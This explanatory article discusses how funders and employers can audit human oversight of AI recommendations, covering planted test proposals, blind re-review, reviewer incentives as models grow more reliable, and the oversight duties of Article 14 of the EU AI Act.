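One kind of audit mixes proposals known to be good in with the real ones. The funder takes old proposals that led to successful projects, changes the names and dates, and has the model assess them. It sends the ones the model wrongly rejects to reviewers as part of their normal work. Half of the reviewers see only the model's recommendation, and half also see its rationale. The difference between the two groups' rejection rates is the net effect of the rationales. The funder should use mistakes the model makes without being told to argue for rejection, because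 rationales written on request may be easier or harder to recognize as wrong than the ones reviewers normally get.

If the true rejection rates are 40% and 70%, as in the earlier example, the funder needs about 42 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 40% and 50%, it needs about 390 in each. Both figures are for independent decisions, so the audit should use many different proposals. With only a few, one unusually convincing rationale could largely determine the result.

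Planting past successes among the real applications has drawbacks besides taking up reviewers' time. The funder should tell reviewers that some proposals are plants, but not which ones, and has to remove the plants before ranking the real applicants. Past successes are also a biased sample because an earlier panel liked them, so they exclude unconventional proposals that no panel would have recognised as good.

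Blind re-review can estimate how many real proposals a funder wrongly rejected. New reviewers read a random sample of the rejected proposals, mixed with accepted ones, without seeing the model's output or the first decision. If the funder rejected 1,000 proposals and the new reviewers would fund 8 of the 100 rejected proposals they read, that suggests about 80 wrongful rejections, with a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 150.

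The new reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly approve 5% of bad proposals, about five of those eight approvals are probably errors, and the true number of wrongful rejections is closer to 30 than 80. Re-reviewing two samples, one from reviewers who saw rationales and one from reviewers who saw only recommendations, is more informative. The new reviewers' leniency affects both samples in about the same way, so the difference between them is more reliable than either total. To learn how rejected projects would have turned out, a funder would have to fund a few of them at random.

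Any audit should report results for accept and reject recommendations separately. Suppose a model wrongly recommends accepting 100 candidates and wrongly recommends rejecting another 100. One team of reviewers correctly overrides 55 of each. Another overrides 80 of the wrong accept recommendations but only 30 of the wrong reject recommendations. Both teams have a correct override rate of 55%, but the first loses 45 good candidates and the second loses 70. The October paper on multimodal judges similarly recommends separating results for correct and incorrect answers. Explanations lowered its judges' average accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by more than 12 points.

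The funder should report wrong overrides as well as correct ones. A reviewer who overrides every recommendation catches all of the model's mistakes, and would look perfect if the funder reported only correct overrides.

### Paying people to check a model that is rarely wrong

Most of these measures depend on reviewers' effort, which seems less worthwhile as models improve. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human–AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports their finding that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. An organisation may then do better to leave the AI unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or even to choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

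A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer €10 worth of effort, and she gets a fee for each candidate unless a mistake comes to light. If she skips the check, she loses the fee only when the model was wrong. For the check to be worth her while, the fee must be at least

€10 ÷ probability that skipping the check leads to a discovered mistake

If the model is wrong 10% of the time and the funder discovers every mistake, the fee is €100. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the fee is €1,000. Funders seldom discover wrongful rejections, however. If the funder discovers only one in ten at that error rate, the fee rises to €10,000, which no funder would pay.

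A funder can plant proposals whose quality it already knows and pay reviewers for judging them correctly. If one in 20 of the model's rejections is a planted good proposal, the funder can pay €200 each time a reviewer overturns the rejection of one. A reviewer who catches every plant then earns an average of €10 per rejection reviewed, however reliable the model is. She could also collect every bonus by overturning every rejection, so the funder would have to plant bad proposals too and deduct money when she accepts them.

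Paying people for accuracy has helped only a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong. People who could use it answered 9% of questions correctly, or 16% when they were paid for accuracy, compared with 27% for people without AI. Some of those who asked the model would have been right on their own. The experiment measured accuracy rather than rejections, and people have more reason to check a model that is usually wrong than the models most organisations use.

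Bastani and Cachon also recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know what to check. A funder could apply this without changing its model. If audits show that the model is nearly always right about missing prototypes but often wrong about study designs, reviewers can accept its claims about prototypes and spend their time on the methods sections.

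### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires oversight that people can carry out, but it leaves most of the practical choices open. According to the European Commission's current text, overseers must be able to understand a high-risk system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

These duties don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Stand-alone systems include those used in employment, so an employer that screens job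 applicants with a model would have to prepare for the earlier date.

The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the awareness requirement difficult to enforce. It also criticises the law for focusing on AI providers, when the system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. A provider can tell an employer that people tend to over-rely on AI, but the employer decides how much time its staff have to review each application.

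For systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article has no similar rule for a recommendation to reject someone.
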